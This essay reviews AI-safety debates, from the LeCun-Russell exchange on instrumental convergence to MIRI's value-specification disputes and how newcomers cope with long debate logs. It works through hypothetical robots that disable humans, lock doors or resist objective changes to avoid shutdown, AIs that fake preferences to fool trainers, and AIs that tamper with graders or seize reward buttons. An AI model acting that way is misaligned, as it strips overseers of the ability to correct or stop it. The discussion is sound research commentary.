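In September 2019, *Scientific American* published *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an opinion piece by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that people overestimate the risk of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. In their view, AI lacks the survival instinct that humans evolved because it never needed to evolve.

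LeCun shared the piece on Facebook. Ben Pace, who works on LessWrong, later copied the comments to the Alignment Forum "for posterity", under the title *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The first comment, by Elliot Olds, pointed out that the people who worry about AI are worried about instrumental convergence, which doesn't assume any drive to dominate. An AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, for example, would resist shutdown because it can't trade while off. Olds complained that LeCun had never addressed this argument directly.

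Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, put the argument in mathematical form. He described a toy Markov decision process, a model in which an agent chooses actions that lead to outcomes and rewards with known probabilities. The agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch it off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for fetching coffee then includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that this requires no hatred, desire for power or built-in survival instinct.

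Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, asked LeCun to respond. LeCun gave five replies:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to preserve itself, so you can turn it off.
2. Nobody would be stupid enough to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal without building safeguards into it.
3. Designers would have a way to add new terms to the machine's objective when it misbehaved, much as people shape each other with education and laws.
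4. Even a superintelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack. A virus is far less intelligent than you are, and it can still kill you.
5. A second machine designed only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power, because specialized machines always beat general ones.

Zador objected to Russell's claim that switching off the human is the best plan. He argued that if the robot isn't all-powerful, attacking people is risky because they will retaliate, perhaps with robots built to protect them. If it is all-powerful, he said, it has endless other ways to survive, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that switching off the human is the best plan in the problem he had defined, and that Zador was changing it. He added that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid.

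### The coffee problem in numbers

Much of this disagreement is about which version of the problem is realistic, and a little arithmetic makes the versions easier to compare. Let the coffee be worth *V* = 1, and let *p* = 1% be the chance that the human shuts the robot down before it delivers. If the robot goes straight for the coffee, it can expect (1 − *p*) × *V* = 0.99. If it disables the human first, at a cost of *c*, it is certain to deliver and gets *V* − *c*. So disabling the human is the better plan whenever *c* is less than *p* × *V*, which here is 0.01. (The sums are the same if the robot disables its off switch and leaves the human alone.)

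| Version | Fetch the coffee | Disable the human, then fetch | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling is free | 0.99 | 1 | Disable |
| Disabling costs 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.98 | Fetch |
| Designers subtract 10 for disabling | 0.99 | −9 | Fetch |

Russell is right about his version, in which disabling the human carries no penalty. The robot gains only 0.01 by disabling the human, but an agent that always picks the option with the highest value will still do it. Making *p* smaller reduces the gain but doesn't eliminate it.

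With a cost of 0.02, which could represent the risk that people fight back, Zador is right because the cost outweighs the benefit. But if the chance of shutdown rises to 3%, fetching directly is worth 0.97 and the robot does better by disabling the human. The same is true if the robot becomes capable enough to bring the cost below 0.01. A robot that is safe for Zador's reason may therefore stop being safe as it improves, or as people become more inclined to switch it off.

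LeCun's second reply was to subtract points for disabling a human. Any penalty above 0.01 is enough to prevent that, so it doesn't need to be as large as 10. But the robot might also be able to lock the kitchen door so that nobody can reach it. That plan is worth 1 again, because locking the door disables nobody and so isn't penalized. Richard Mallah, another commenter, argued more generally that there are too many such exceptions to add each one to the objective.

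LeCun would answer with his third reply, that the designers can add a penalty for locking doors once they notice the robot doing it. That works only if the robot doesn't stop them, and its current objective gives it a reason to do so, because the new penalty would lower its expected coffee from 1 to 0.99. Russell's argument about the off switch also applies to any other way of correcting the machine.

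LeCun's first reply is correct for a single errand, but most useful machines have jobs more like a repeated errand. Suppose the robot has to fetch a coffee every day for 100 days, with a 1% chance each day that someone shuts it down for good. It can expect to fetch about 63 coffees if it leaves people alone and 100 if it disables them on the first morning.

### How far the debate got

Partway through the debate, Bengio summarized both sides as a chain of replies. In his summary, LeCun and Zador claimed that nobody would build in a drive to dominate, Russell answered that nobody has to, and the question became whether designers can get an AI's values right. Russell had not directly answered LeCun's idea of defensive machines, so Bengio inferred from a sarcastic remark about the National Rifle Association that Russell thought such machines would have weapons and might have the wrong values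 too. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem while Russell was not. Bengio also warned that one greedy or foolish person could release a dangerous AI on purpose, a danger the others had hardly discussed.

Zador agreed with much of Bengio's summary, and LeCun made two corrections. He said that societies have spent millennia designing objectives for superhuman entities such as corporations, and that the defensive machines would be more like police, with authority only over other AIs. The summary helped because it gave people something definite to correct, but it came less than halfway through the thread, and several good arguments came later.

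One argument was about Facebook itself, which LeCun said had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell said this proved his point, because capable people had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. LeCun found it unremarkable, because the company had noticed bad side effects and corrected them. The example counts against LeCun's second reply, that nobody would be so stupid, but it supports his third, at least for a system that doesn't resist correction and whose harms are visible.

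LeCun also proposed using powerful AIs to set the objectives of other powerful AIs. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces outputs such as images and a second judges whether they look real. Bengio, who had helped invent these networks, replied that such judges tend to be biased. If you freeze the judge and train the other network to score well with it, you end up with a single kind of output that the judge happens to rate highly. This objection is more specific than anything in the opening exchange, and it applies to any scheme in which one AI grades another.

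Toward the end, LeCun suggested that he and Russell might agree that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update an AI's objective and must do so when bad effects appear. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity and whose objective people couldn't change. This may well be their main disagreement. Bengio replied that as agents become more powerful, mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react. Pace's copy ends there, without a reply from Russell.

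### Turner's review

About a year later, LessWrong users were choosing the best posts of 2019, and someone nominated Pace's copy. Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought it might help newcomers who wanted to orient themselves by the views of leaders in the field. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, wrote in a review that the debate was historically important but "really, really confused", and that it might disorient a newcomer. He also doubted that anyone had significantly changed their mind.

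Turner had spent the summer of 2019 trying to prove a theorem about instrumental convergence and had not finished when the thread appeared. He thought all the participants had missed the same technical point. In his view, they should have chosen an environment to represent the real world, stated their beliefs about which objectives an AI might have, and then debated the probability that seeking power is the best strategy (or the one that training produces).

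Suppose, for example, that a robot can end up switched off, in the kitchen, in the garage or in the garden. You don't know its goal, so you assume it is equally likely to value any of the four most. There is then a three in four chance that it has a reason to avoid being switched off. Even without a built-in survival instinct, it tends to avoid shutdown because staying on leaves more possibilities open.

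Russell had shown that a goal and an environment exist in which disabling the human is the best plan. Zador's reply was in effect about how common such cases are. He compared Russell's killer robot to someone who is asked for two numbers that add up to 4 and offers 642 and −638, a valid but unnatural answer. Without a way to count cases, neither could show that the other was wrong. Turner also blamed the lack of such a method for one of LeCun's weaker arguments, that subgoals must be much less powerful than built-in drives because orangutans, which are not social animals, don't try to dominate anyone.

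Turner himself found a limit to his correction. His theorems describe the best possible strategy for a given objective, but in 2022, after years of work on such strategies, he realized he had almost no evidence that trained agents actually aim to maximize their reward. LeCun had said something similar in the thread when he told Russell that AI systems of 2019 were trained in advance to optimize an objective and then carried out their tasks without regard to it. Turner's version of the question is clearer than the one Russell and Zador were arguing about, but his theorems do not settle the part in parentheses, about what training produces, which may matter most.

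Other readers got more out of the thread. One said it helped them understand experts who aren't worried about alignment. The same reader called a Facebook thread "a terrible format for a public debate" and said they would never have found the thread without Pace's copy. About forty later posts and comments link to that copy, including several comments under Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*.

### What did GPT-4 show about MIRI's old arguments?

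In 2023, AI researcher Matthew Barnett posted *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* on LessWrong, about a type of story that MIRI had often told. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a machine that grants wishes literally. If you ask it to move your elderly mother away from the center of a burning building, it throws her out instead of carrying her to safety. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room.

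Barnett argued that MIRI had considered two separate tasks difficult. The first was to specify human values, by which he meant producing an explicit function that rates any outcome about as well as an ordinary person could. The second was to make an AI care about maximizing that function. He thought GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that year, showed that the first task was easier than MIRI had believed. You can describe an outcome to it, ask whether the outcome is good, and usually get a sensible answer. Barnett concluded that people at MIRI should become somewhat more optimistic.

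He insisted he was not accusing MIRI of thinking AIs would fail to understand human values. An AI that merely understands those values might lie about them or stay silent, so you couldn't use it as a rating function, whereas GPT-4 gives its ratings openly.

Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger replied in the comments. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He had told the story about the mother to show that what we want is complicated, which makes it harder to get into an AI's preferences. He compared using better predictions to solve that problem to using better ball bearings to build a perpetual motion machine. Soares quoted his own paper on value learning to show that he had always distinguished understanding what people want from caring about it. Bensinger went through Barnett's quotations one by one.

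Barnett answered in an addendum that MIRI's staff were refuting a claim he had explicitly rejected, and he noted how many votes their replies had received. One commenter pointed to a paragraph that made his distinction clear and wondered how the others had missed it. Barnett admitted adding that paragraph later, but thought an earlier one had made essentially the same point. The post now also opens with a warning against the misreading. Today's readers therefore see a clearer text than the one MIRI's staff answered, and may judge their replies too harshly.

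### What the post alone leaves out

The argument improved as the participants cleared up the misunderstanding, so Barnett's post is a poor guide to where it ended up.

Bensinger asked what consulting an AI about values adds, since a machine could already consult a person. Commenters answered that a person is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model can answer an enormous number of questions while another AI trains, and can be part of the same system. That is a fair point about convenience, but it doesn't help with situations that a person would also misjudge, which are the ones Bensinger and his colleagues worry about most.

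Bensinger also conceded that MIRI's use of the term "value specification" had probably been needlessly confusing. MIRI had adopted the term in 2014 for the part of alignment that would remain if you could already make an AI reliably pursue something simple, such as producing as much diamond as possible. Bensinger called this part smallish but not trivial.

Another exchange was about why it should be harder to teach an AI to care about the right things than to understand them. Bensinger argued that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, because its predictions fail, but not when it has the wrong preferences. An AI that wants to calculate digits of pi may pretend to want diamonds if it realizes that its programmers prefer this, and training will not distinguish the pretense from a real desire. A commenter called 1a3orn replied that developers choose what training punishes, so if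 half of the examples test for good behavior, training penalizes bad preferences just as it penalizes bad predictions. Bensinger's argument is close to the one Soares gave Shah in 2021, and 1a3orn's reply is strongest for systems whose behavior people can still check.

Soares at first said he could "only barely maybe half-see" Barnett's point, but several replies later he had explained his own view much more fully. He denied that ordinary people can say directly what a superintelligence should aim for, and suggested instead pointing the AI at whatever careful people would choose. If this worked, he didn't think specifying values was all that hard. He estimated that choosing a worthwhile goal was less than a fifth of the alignment problem, and thought most of the difficulty lay in aiming an AI at any goal at all. The post doesn't mention that Soares, one of the three people it criticizes,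 thought its main subject might have a fairly simple solution.

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether Barnett meant using a language model to grade outcomes, training a more independent AI on those grades, and assuming that someone finds a way to make the second AI really pursue what the grades reward. He also asked whether the second AI would aim for whatever earns a high grade, which would give it a reason to tamper with the grader, or for whatever *would* earn a high grade if nobody had tampered. Barnett said the design was basically what he was proposing, with caveats about engineering, and gave the general strategy a better than 50% chance of working to his satisfaction. He had in mind something like the second aim. Kokotajlo noted that even an AI with that aim might produce harmful text if it found an input that fooled the grader. He doubted that the plan would work and wanted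 Barnett to explain it in detail.

These points are mixed in with a lot of discussion of who said what in 2008. Another commenter, after "wading through" the thread, thought people were using "human values" in two senses. Barnett and most commenters meant what people say when you ask them. MIRI meant something closer to what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it much longer, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. GPT-4 is good evidence about human values in the first sense, but much weaker evidence about the second.

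In May 2024 the dispute moved to the comments on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, after Yudkowsky added a note to the essay complaining that people were misrepresenting it. Barnett responded with a clearer version of his argument. He argued that if you have a function that rates outcomes reliably, the AI only has to care about that function, which is simple to point to, and no longer has to care about something complicated. Yudkowsky replied that a function has to exist somewhere physically. If it is a person pressing a button, an AI that experiments enough will discover that the button is what counts, and it could drug the person or seize the button. Barnett thought supervisors could stay in control, because judging an AI's work is usually easier than producing it and because they could use simpler AI tools to help. This exchange reaches a real disagreement much faster than the one in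 2023, but it is beneath an essay from 2007, where few readers of Barnett's post would look for it.

On the historical question, both sides seem partly right. MIRI's staff did treat specifying values as a separate problem, as Barnett said, but they considered it the smaller one, as they said. GPT-4 was good news about the part they thought mattered less. A year after publishing the post, Barnett still stood by its content but called its wording careless. He agreed with a reviewer who found the post important but badly executed, and who thought the discussion had essentially failed to make progress. That last judgment seems too harsh on the comments by Soares, Bensinger and Kokotajlo, though they are easy to miss.

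### Arguments in private documents

Anyone can read a public thread, even if it is hard to search. Researchers also argue in the margins of shared Google Docs, and outsiders usually can't know that these arguments took place. The documents that Ngo and Soares wrote between debates are an exception, because MIRI published them with the logs. Turner's review of the Facebook thread is a partial exception, because it links to a Google Doc where he annotated the debate line by line and put most of his detailed criticism.

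Turner has also described how such a document changed his own mind. He had complained that people in comment threads mostly defend what they already believe. Another researcher, who had been arguing with him about whether AIs would deceive their trainers, replied that this was inevitable, because a few short comments can't convey enough to change the mind of either person when both have thought about a subject for years. The researcher thought the only good way to discuss such things was in person and in private, and that LessWrong was one of the least bad alternatives.

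About a year later, Turner wrote that he no longer believed this explanation. Within two weeks in early 2022, he had abandoned the whole view of alignment he had formed over four years. Another researcher, Quintin Pope, had persuaded him with arguments made mostly in Google Docs comments. Those comments are as short as public ones, so Turner concluded that length wasn't the real obstacle. He thought people in public threads put a lot of effort into not looking wrong.

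This is one person's recollection, and Turner and Pope may simply have worked well together. But it fits the Barnett thread, where participants spent many comments defending what they had once written. It also means that a student could read everything Turner published before and after 2022 without finding the exchange that explains the change. During the argument with Barnett, Yudkowsky wished that someone had archived all his past conversations in one place so he could search them and show what he had said.

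## What do long and scattered debates cost a newcomer?

Unlike Yudkowsky, a newcomer was not there for these arguments and has to find and read them. The reading time for the MIRI logs can be estimated.

### Hours of reading

In *Two Podcast Opportunities* (December 29, 2021), Fin Moorhouse, who posts on the EA Forum as finm, guessed that the series came to about 14 hours. He wanted volunteers to read the logs aloud, because many people would love to read them but didn't have time to "trawl through that much text". He made this guess before the last three logs came out in February 2022.

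Those three are in Peter Barnett's AI-generated audio edition, *2021 MIRI Conversations* (2025). (He works at MIRI and is not the Matthew Barnett who argued about GPT-4.) The three recordings run for 1 hour 1 minute, 1 hour 13 minutes, and 2 hours 46 minutes, or 5 hours together. Adding them to Moorhouse's guess gives about 19 hours of audio.

Most people read faster than a narrator speaks. If the narration runs at 150 words a minute, 19 hours is about 171,000 words, roughly as long as two ordinary nonfiction books. The table gives reading times at 240 words a minute, a normal speed for nonfiction, and at 150, for someone who often stops to reread. Times for comments are based on an assumed average of 150 words each.

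| Material | Words | At 240 words a minute | At 150 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The logs and the two essays | 171,000 | 12 hours | 19 hours |
| The same, plus the closing discussion | 201,000 | 14 hours | 22 hours |
| The same, plus 50 comments on each log and essay | 306,000 | 21 hours | 34 hours |

The closing discussion that MIRI opened on LessWrong has 199 comments. The 50 comments in the last row are an assumed number, used to show how quickly comments add up on a single site.

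These figures are rough. Moorhouse did not explain how he got 14 hours, and if he meant silent reading, the logs and essays would take about 17 hours at the faster speed. But under any of these assumptions, someone who reads for an hour each evening will need at least about two weeks, not counting the background material.

Listening on a commute would help, but good recordings were slow to arrive. Several people answered Moorhouse's post with offers to read. One commenter guaranteed at least $500 for a microphone and $20 an hour for the work, up to $1,500 in total. Machine-read versions of many of the logs already existed, and a reader of the first log asked for a different voice for each speaker, since it is hard to follow an argument without knowing who is talking. Almost four years later, Barnett made an edition with different voices because he thought there was still no good audio version.

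### Finding the right page

The titles of the logs are little help to someone looking for a particular argument. Bensinger's contents page for the *2021 MIRI Conversations* lists twelve logs, two essays and a closing discussion. Eleven of the logs have speakers' names in their titles, and three of those titles end in "on AI progress". The only title on the page that makes a claim is that of Yudkowsky's essay, "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works".

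MIRI's own index is better, because it summarizes each log in a few lines. A reader looking for Soares's laser will find the passage quoted there, under a log whose title mentions only Ngo and Yudkowsky. But a few lines can't cover everything in a conversation of several hours, and the index omits Ngo's question about an AI that proves theorems, which he and Yudkowsky discussed for a month. One reader's wiki page on the MIRI conversations describes the September 14 log as jumping between many topics, some about AI and some about how to reason.

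MIRI also published most of the logs on four sites, its own blog, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum, and each copy has different comments. Under the EA Forum copy of the first log, between Ngo and Yudkowsky, someone proposed hiding so much about physics and human biology from an AI that it couldn't model the world well enough to take over. The proposal bears on Yudkowsky's claim that an AI able to save the world could also destroy it, but a person reading the log on LessWrong won't see it. A newcomer who wants to know whether anyone has already answered an objection has to check several sites.

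Searching by keyword works only if you know which words people used. *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment* reports 22 responses to a 2022 questionnaire, about half of them from people who published mainly on the Alignment Forum. Respondents felt there were too many papers and posts to read. One wanted help finding out whether someone had "already thought about the same thing but with different names for everything". Most respondents were already doing research, and a newcomer, who knows fewer of the names, is likely to find it harder to search for earlier work.

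Newcomers may also find proposals that people have since abandoned. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, an attempt to list all current work, says the field has almost no common knowledge of what people have abandoned or renamed, or why. Someone who finds a promising idea in a 2021 thread can't tell from the thread whether the person who proposed it still believes in it.

### Following the argument

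Even after a reader has found the right log, answers often appear far from their questions. Ngo asked Yudkowsky to respond to Christiano's essay on takeoff, and the response is in the next log, Yudkowsky and Christiano. Yudkowsky explained the connection in a note that he added in November, above messages from September. The last log, Shah and Yudkowsky, begins with Shah's summaries of the debate with Ngo and with extracts from the public comments on it. A reader who follows Ngo's side by opening only the logs with his name in the title will miss these.

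MIRI used colors to help readers keep track. In the last log, the colors distinguish the main chat, other chat, emails and later follow-ups. Readers can see what kind of text they are looking at, but they still have to work out which earlier remark it answers.

Sometimes a participant deliberately withheld an explanation. At the start of the October 4 log of his discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo asked how they should proceed, since Yudkowsky thought it would be a mistake to directly explain his model of the difference between chimpanzees and humans. That difference is one of Yudkowsky's main reasons for expecting sudden jumps in AI. A reader who began with an earlier log might spend a long time looking for his explanation of it.

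Readers also need a lot of background to follow the logs. In its index, MIRI recommends older reading and two other recent discussions, one about what anyone could still usefully do and one containing Soares's comments on a report about power-seeking AI. In a later argument on LessWrong, a commenter suggested far more reading, writing that anyone who wanted to know how Yudkowsky would tackle alignment could read the more than one million words he had published. That would take about 70 hours at 240 words a minute. When pressed, the commenter was unsure what would count as having understood them.

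Looking up a term doesn't always help either. One reader of Ngo and Yudkowsky's debate wanted Yudkowsky to define "pivotal act" and explain why he mentioned it so often. Someone linked to a glossary that defined it as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. The reader found this grandiose and still didn't see why the term mattered. The definition is much broader than what Yudkowsky meant, because it leaves out the need to stop everyone else's dangerous AI. A newcomer who relied on the glossary could understand every sentence of the debate and still miss why Yudkowsky kept rejecting weak, safe systems.

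The logs don't end with an agreed statement of what the participants had settled. MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) invited readers to put questions to five of the main participants that Wednesday, two days after the last and longest of the February logs appeared. Later readers could search the finished discussion for changes of mind, which would take another two or three hours.

### What two surveys found

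In the summer of 2022, the host of AXRP, a podcast about alignment research, surveyed people on how useful they found 24 resources, including books, courses, newsletters and talks. Respondents rated only those they had spent more than half an hour on, from 0 ("not at all" useful) to 4 ("extremely"). They also estimated how likely they were to recommend each one to a newcomer and to a paid researcher, using a scale from 0 to 4 on which each point covered 20 percentage points.

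In the survey, 99 people gave ratings and 139 described themselves. The 139 included 68 who were trying to move into technical alignment work and 30 who were already paid to do it.

| Resource | Usefulness, all respondents | Newcomers would recommend to newcomers | Professionals would recommend to newcomers | Professionals would recommend to peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, a research program | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 or lower |
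| Conversations with researchers at conferences | 3.1 | 2.6 or lower | 2.8 or lower | 3.7 |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.4 or lower |
| Rob Miles's explanatory videos | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 2.6 |

Professionals recommended conversations to one another more strongly than anything else on the list, but both groups were keener to send newcomers to a course or a video. These ratings were of live conversations, so they may not apply to written dialogues. Someone talking to a researcher at a conference can interrupt to ask what a word means, which a reader of a log can't do. Conversations may also have scored lower as a recommendation for newcomers because they are hard to arrange, whereas transcripts are easy to find.

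The survey's list included three series of posts from the Alignment Forum but neither the MIRI logs nor any comment thread. Adding the logs would not have been enough, because someone who stopped after half an hour, less than 3% of the 19 hours of audio, could have rated them alongside someone who finished. According to the survey, the respondents also weren't a random sample, and people who avoid a resource may be the ones who wouldn't find it useful.

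The second survey was about what made the field unpleasant or difficult to work in. Apart Research, an AI safety research group, ran it in spring 2022, asking people for their "pain points" through a short online form and interviews of about half an hour. Anyone who considered themselves associated with AI safety research could take part, and the group hoped for more than 100 responses and 40 interviews.

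Several of the complaints on Apart's list match the difficulties above:

- Researchers use unclear definitions, and "slow takeoff" and "fast takeoff" are misleading names, since a slow takeoff may bring AGI sooner.
- Arguments often skip important steps and go deep into one way that AI could fail.
- It is hard to keep up with research or to see how far the field has got.
- There are few people available to supervise beginners.

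In another entry on the list, someone complains that there are no good arguments against alignment being a problem, and that nobody has an incentive to produce them. They name Christiano as the best example of someone who does. By then, MIRI had published many hours of Christiano, Ngo and Shah disagreeing with Yudkowsky, and LeCun's and Zador's objections had been online since 2019. The list doesn't show whether the person had read all of this and found it weak, or had never come across it.

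Apart's list doesn't show how many people had each complaint, so we can't tell which problems are common. None of the complaints is about comment threads or dialogues, and a beginner confused by a term might have met it in a paper, a lecture or a log.

Both surveys date from 2022, and more recent ones have covered other topics. For example, *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists which areas of AI reliability and security research were most promising. Nobody seems to have asked newcomers which logs or threads they tried to read, where they stopped, and what they thought the participants had argued. Even a small study of that kind would tell us more about the burden this format puts on newcomers than the existing surveys do.

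### What individual readers say

The reader who was puzzled by pivotal acts also admitted to not having finished the log. The reader complained that Ngo kept offering summaries of Yudkowsky's position that called for a "yes" or "no", and that Yudkowsky answered with something else. This surprised the reader because Yudkowsky had explained things well elsewhere.

A defender replied that those answers amounted to "yes, in the following sense", and that Ngo would have learned less from a bare "yes" because his questions contained ambiguous words such as "agentic". The discussion that followed supported this point, because the defender and the reader turned out to mean different things by "agentic". The defender meant an AI that models the world and searches for ways to bring about particular outcomes. The reader meant one that also tries to get its plans carried out, for example by lying to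 the person who will decide whether to follow them. But a "yes" followed by the qualification, which is what the reader had asked for, would have helped a newcomer.

Other newcomers have described a more general confusion. One researcher spent a year trying to get into alignment and found it hard to work out what was going on, then wrote a 4,000-word overview of the field's main approaches. One reader, who had already read three of the best-known books on the subject and plenty of forum posts, said they couldn't have told those approaches apart before reading the overview. It takes 17 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Writing it took about 70 hours, including work on a longer version, and more than 30 people gave feedback.

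Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, reviewed one log that he thought might be the best in the series. In the review, he regretted spending about two years building a community of alignment organizations whose plans assumed that Yudkowsky's arguments were false. He now thought this had mostly made the world worse, partly through too much optimism about technical progress and about what good relations with AI companies could achieve. He believed that engaging with the dialogues more closely, or discussing them more, would have prevented "one of the biggest mistakes in my life".

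Shorter logs would have solved only part of Habryka's problem. He had helped edit an early version of the log months before MIRI published it, and it still didn't change his plans in time. He attributed this mostly to incentives, since many people's jobs and funding depend on these arguments being wrong, and anyone who accepts them has much less idea of what to do next. He did think that more accessible dialogues might have helped, as might conversations in which people who already agreed with Yudkowsky discussed the implications.

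Whether Habryka was mistaken to ignore the logs depends on whether Yudkowsky was right. Another user replied that Yudkowsky was "quite wrong", and that GPT models had shown that an AI can be fairly intelligent without being an agent. If that user is right, ignoring the logs did Habryka no harm.

Peter Barnett had a happier experience when he listened to the whole series in 2025. He found the participants prescient and enjoyed Christiano and Yudkowsky's predictions, some of which he thought people could begin to judge. He works at MIRI and liked the logs enough to make a podcast of them, so he isn't a typical listener. But hearing the arguments in order, with their dates, gave him something he might not have got from a list of conclusions.

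### Who can skip the debates?

Perhaps most newcomers don't need to read these debates. A person can take a course, learn to train and test models, and do useful safety work without knowing what Ngo asked Yudkowsky about theorem-proving. The AXRP survey is limited evidence for this, since newcomers and professionals agreed that a course was among the best places to start.

The specialists in *Expert Survey* also favored practical research. They scored each area for importance and for tractability, or how feasible progress is, and *Expert Survey* multiplied the two scores to get the area's "promise", out of 25. Overseeing and monitoring AI agents scored 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability, giving it a promise of 19.7. Six of the ten most promising approaches were about better tests for dangerous capabilities, and practical evaluation generally scored higher than theory. Some scores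 come from as few as four people, so the exact order means little, but the overall preference is clear enough.

In the 17 interviews reported in *Big Picture AI Safety*, a handful of respondents thought that people in AI safety already spent too much time on theories of how their work will help. They probably would not advise a beginner to start by reading chat logs for two weeks.

This argument is convincing for someone starting practical work. A newcomer who wants to build a test for hacking ability will learn more from 19 hours of programming than from 19 hours of reading the logs. The argument is less convincing for funders and heads of organizations, who have to choose what others work on and need a view on whether current methods will still work on much more capable systems. Habryka's regret was about a decision of this kind. Funders and heads of organizations can delegate the reading,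 but then they rely on someone else's judgment of which arguments mattered.

Theoretical researchers need the material for another reason. Someone working on corrigibility could easily spend months on a design without knowing that a commenter showed its flaws years ago, when it had a different name. People who write courses and introductions need the material too, because their students will mostly learn about the debates from those texts. The top-ranked approach in *Expert Survey* was forecasting AI capabilities, which Christiano, Cotra, Shulman and Yudkowsky argued about through most of Part Two. A forecaster today would want newer data, but could still use their disagreement about which past trends count as evidence.

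Even someone who tests models for hacking ability may eventually wonder whether a weak system's good behavior is evidence that a stronger one will behave well. Much of the Shah log is about that question, and the whole log would take about an hour and three quarters to read.

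## How have the long debates been summarized, and how accurately?

Most people curious about these debates will read only a summary. Summarizing them goes back to Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias.

### The 2008 debate and its book

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it took over the world, an event they called "foom". Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to build better tools until it can dominate most industries. He asked readers what would convince them that such a plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team built computer tools in the 1960s partly to help it build more of them. The team didn't come to dominate any industry, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson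 concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky thought the difference was how quickly a project's output improves whatever is doing the improving. An AI that redesigns itself may get better at redesigning itself, while Engelbart didn't become smarter by building a better mouse.

MIRI collected the debate in a free 730-page ebook, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). It contains Hanson's and Yudkowsky's posts, mostly in chronological order, with two guest posts by Carl Shulman and one by James Miller. It then gives the transcript of a 2011 in-person debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, a summary by the researcher Kaj Sotala, and a technical report of about 150 pages by Yudkowsky.

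The book keeps a comment only if one of its authors wrote it, and links to the original posts for the rest. Hanson's second post thanks readers for "lots of thoughtful answers" to the question about UberTool, but the only answer in the book is Yudkowsky's. Some of the comments it keeps are useful. Yudkowsky responded to Hanson's list of factors that help one competitor pull far ahead of the others by complaining that Hanson was misusing the word "unfriendly" and suggesting more factors. Hanson apologized, reworded the sentence and added many of the suggestions. The chapter prints the revised version, so a reader who skips the comments won't know that part of Hanson's list came from Yudkowsky.

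Sotala's 56-page summary is organized by topic, which helps because each argument is scattered across the posts. For example, Hanson brings up Engelbart on page 6, but the chapter in which Yudkowsky answers at length, "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", starts on page 166.

The statistician Olle Häggström reviewed the book in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013). He recommended it "insistently" and found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing. He called Sotala's summary "competent and fair", but he didn't see why MIRI had included it, since it added very little to the debate. But he had just read the whole debate, and a summary is for people who haven't. He preferred Yudkowsky's technical report, which repeats many of the points more rigorously and adds new ones. The report is a flawed replacement for the debate, though, because only one of the debaters wrote it.

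Häggström also gave an example of how a simple version of an argument can do harm. In 1996, as a teenager, Yudkowsky had argued from the observation that computing speeds double every two years. Once AIs do the research, he wrote, the first doubling takes two years, but it makes the AIs think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three months. These times never add up to more than four years, so speed becomes infinite within four years. Häggström had often used this argument to introduce the idea, but came to think that was a mistake, because an intelligent listener easily finds a flaw in it and leaves believing they have refuted the whole idea. But by 2008 Yudkowsky had dropped this version and expected better software to matter more than faster chips.

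Häggström then tried to settle the Engelbart question himself, but couldn't. If writing is 2% of the work of research, even a perfect word processor that eliminated this work would make research only 1 / 0.98 = 1.02 times as fast. If thinking is 90% of the work, an AI that thought infinitely fast would make research 1 / 0.1 = 10 times as fast, limited by the remaining 10%. Yudkowsky could answer that a smarter AI would find ways to speed up that 10% too. Häggström asked why the same isn't true of word processors, and wasn't sure that Yudkowsky had fully dealt with this.

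Shorter accounts tend to present the debate as one about speed. In 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wrote that Hanson expected a gradual change over decades and Yudkowsky expected one that would take between a few hours and a few years. This is a reasonable introduction, but Hanson's early posts are mostly about whether one small team could get far ahead of everyone else, and Yudkowsky suggested "Local vs. Global Takeoff" as a better name for the subject. According to Häggström, Hanson expected people to copy human brains into software, which would quickly transform the whole economy. If AI changed the world in a few years but thousands of firms shared in the change, Yudkowsky would be right by Alexander's summary, but Hanson could fairly say that he had been right about the main question.

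### Ngo's running summaries

Unlike Sotala, who summarized a debate that had ended, Ngo summarized his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky while it was still going on. In his summaries of their first two sessions, he labeled the paragraphs "Eliezer, summarized by Richard" or "Richard, summarized by Richard", and Yudkowsky commented on individual phrases.

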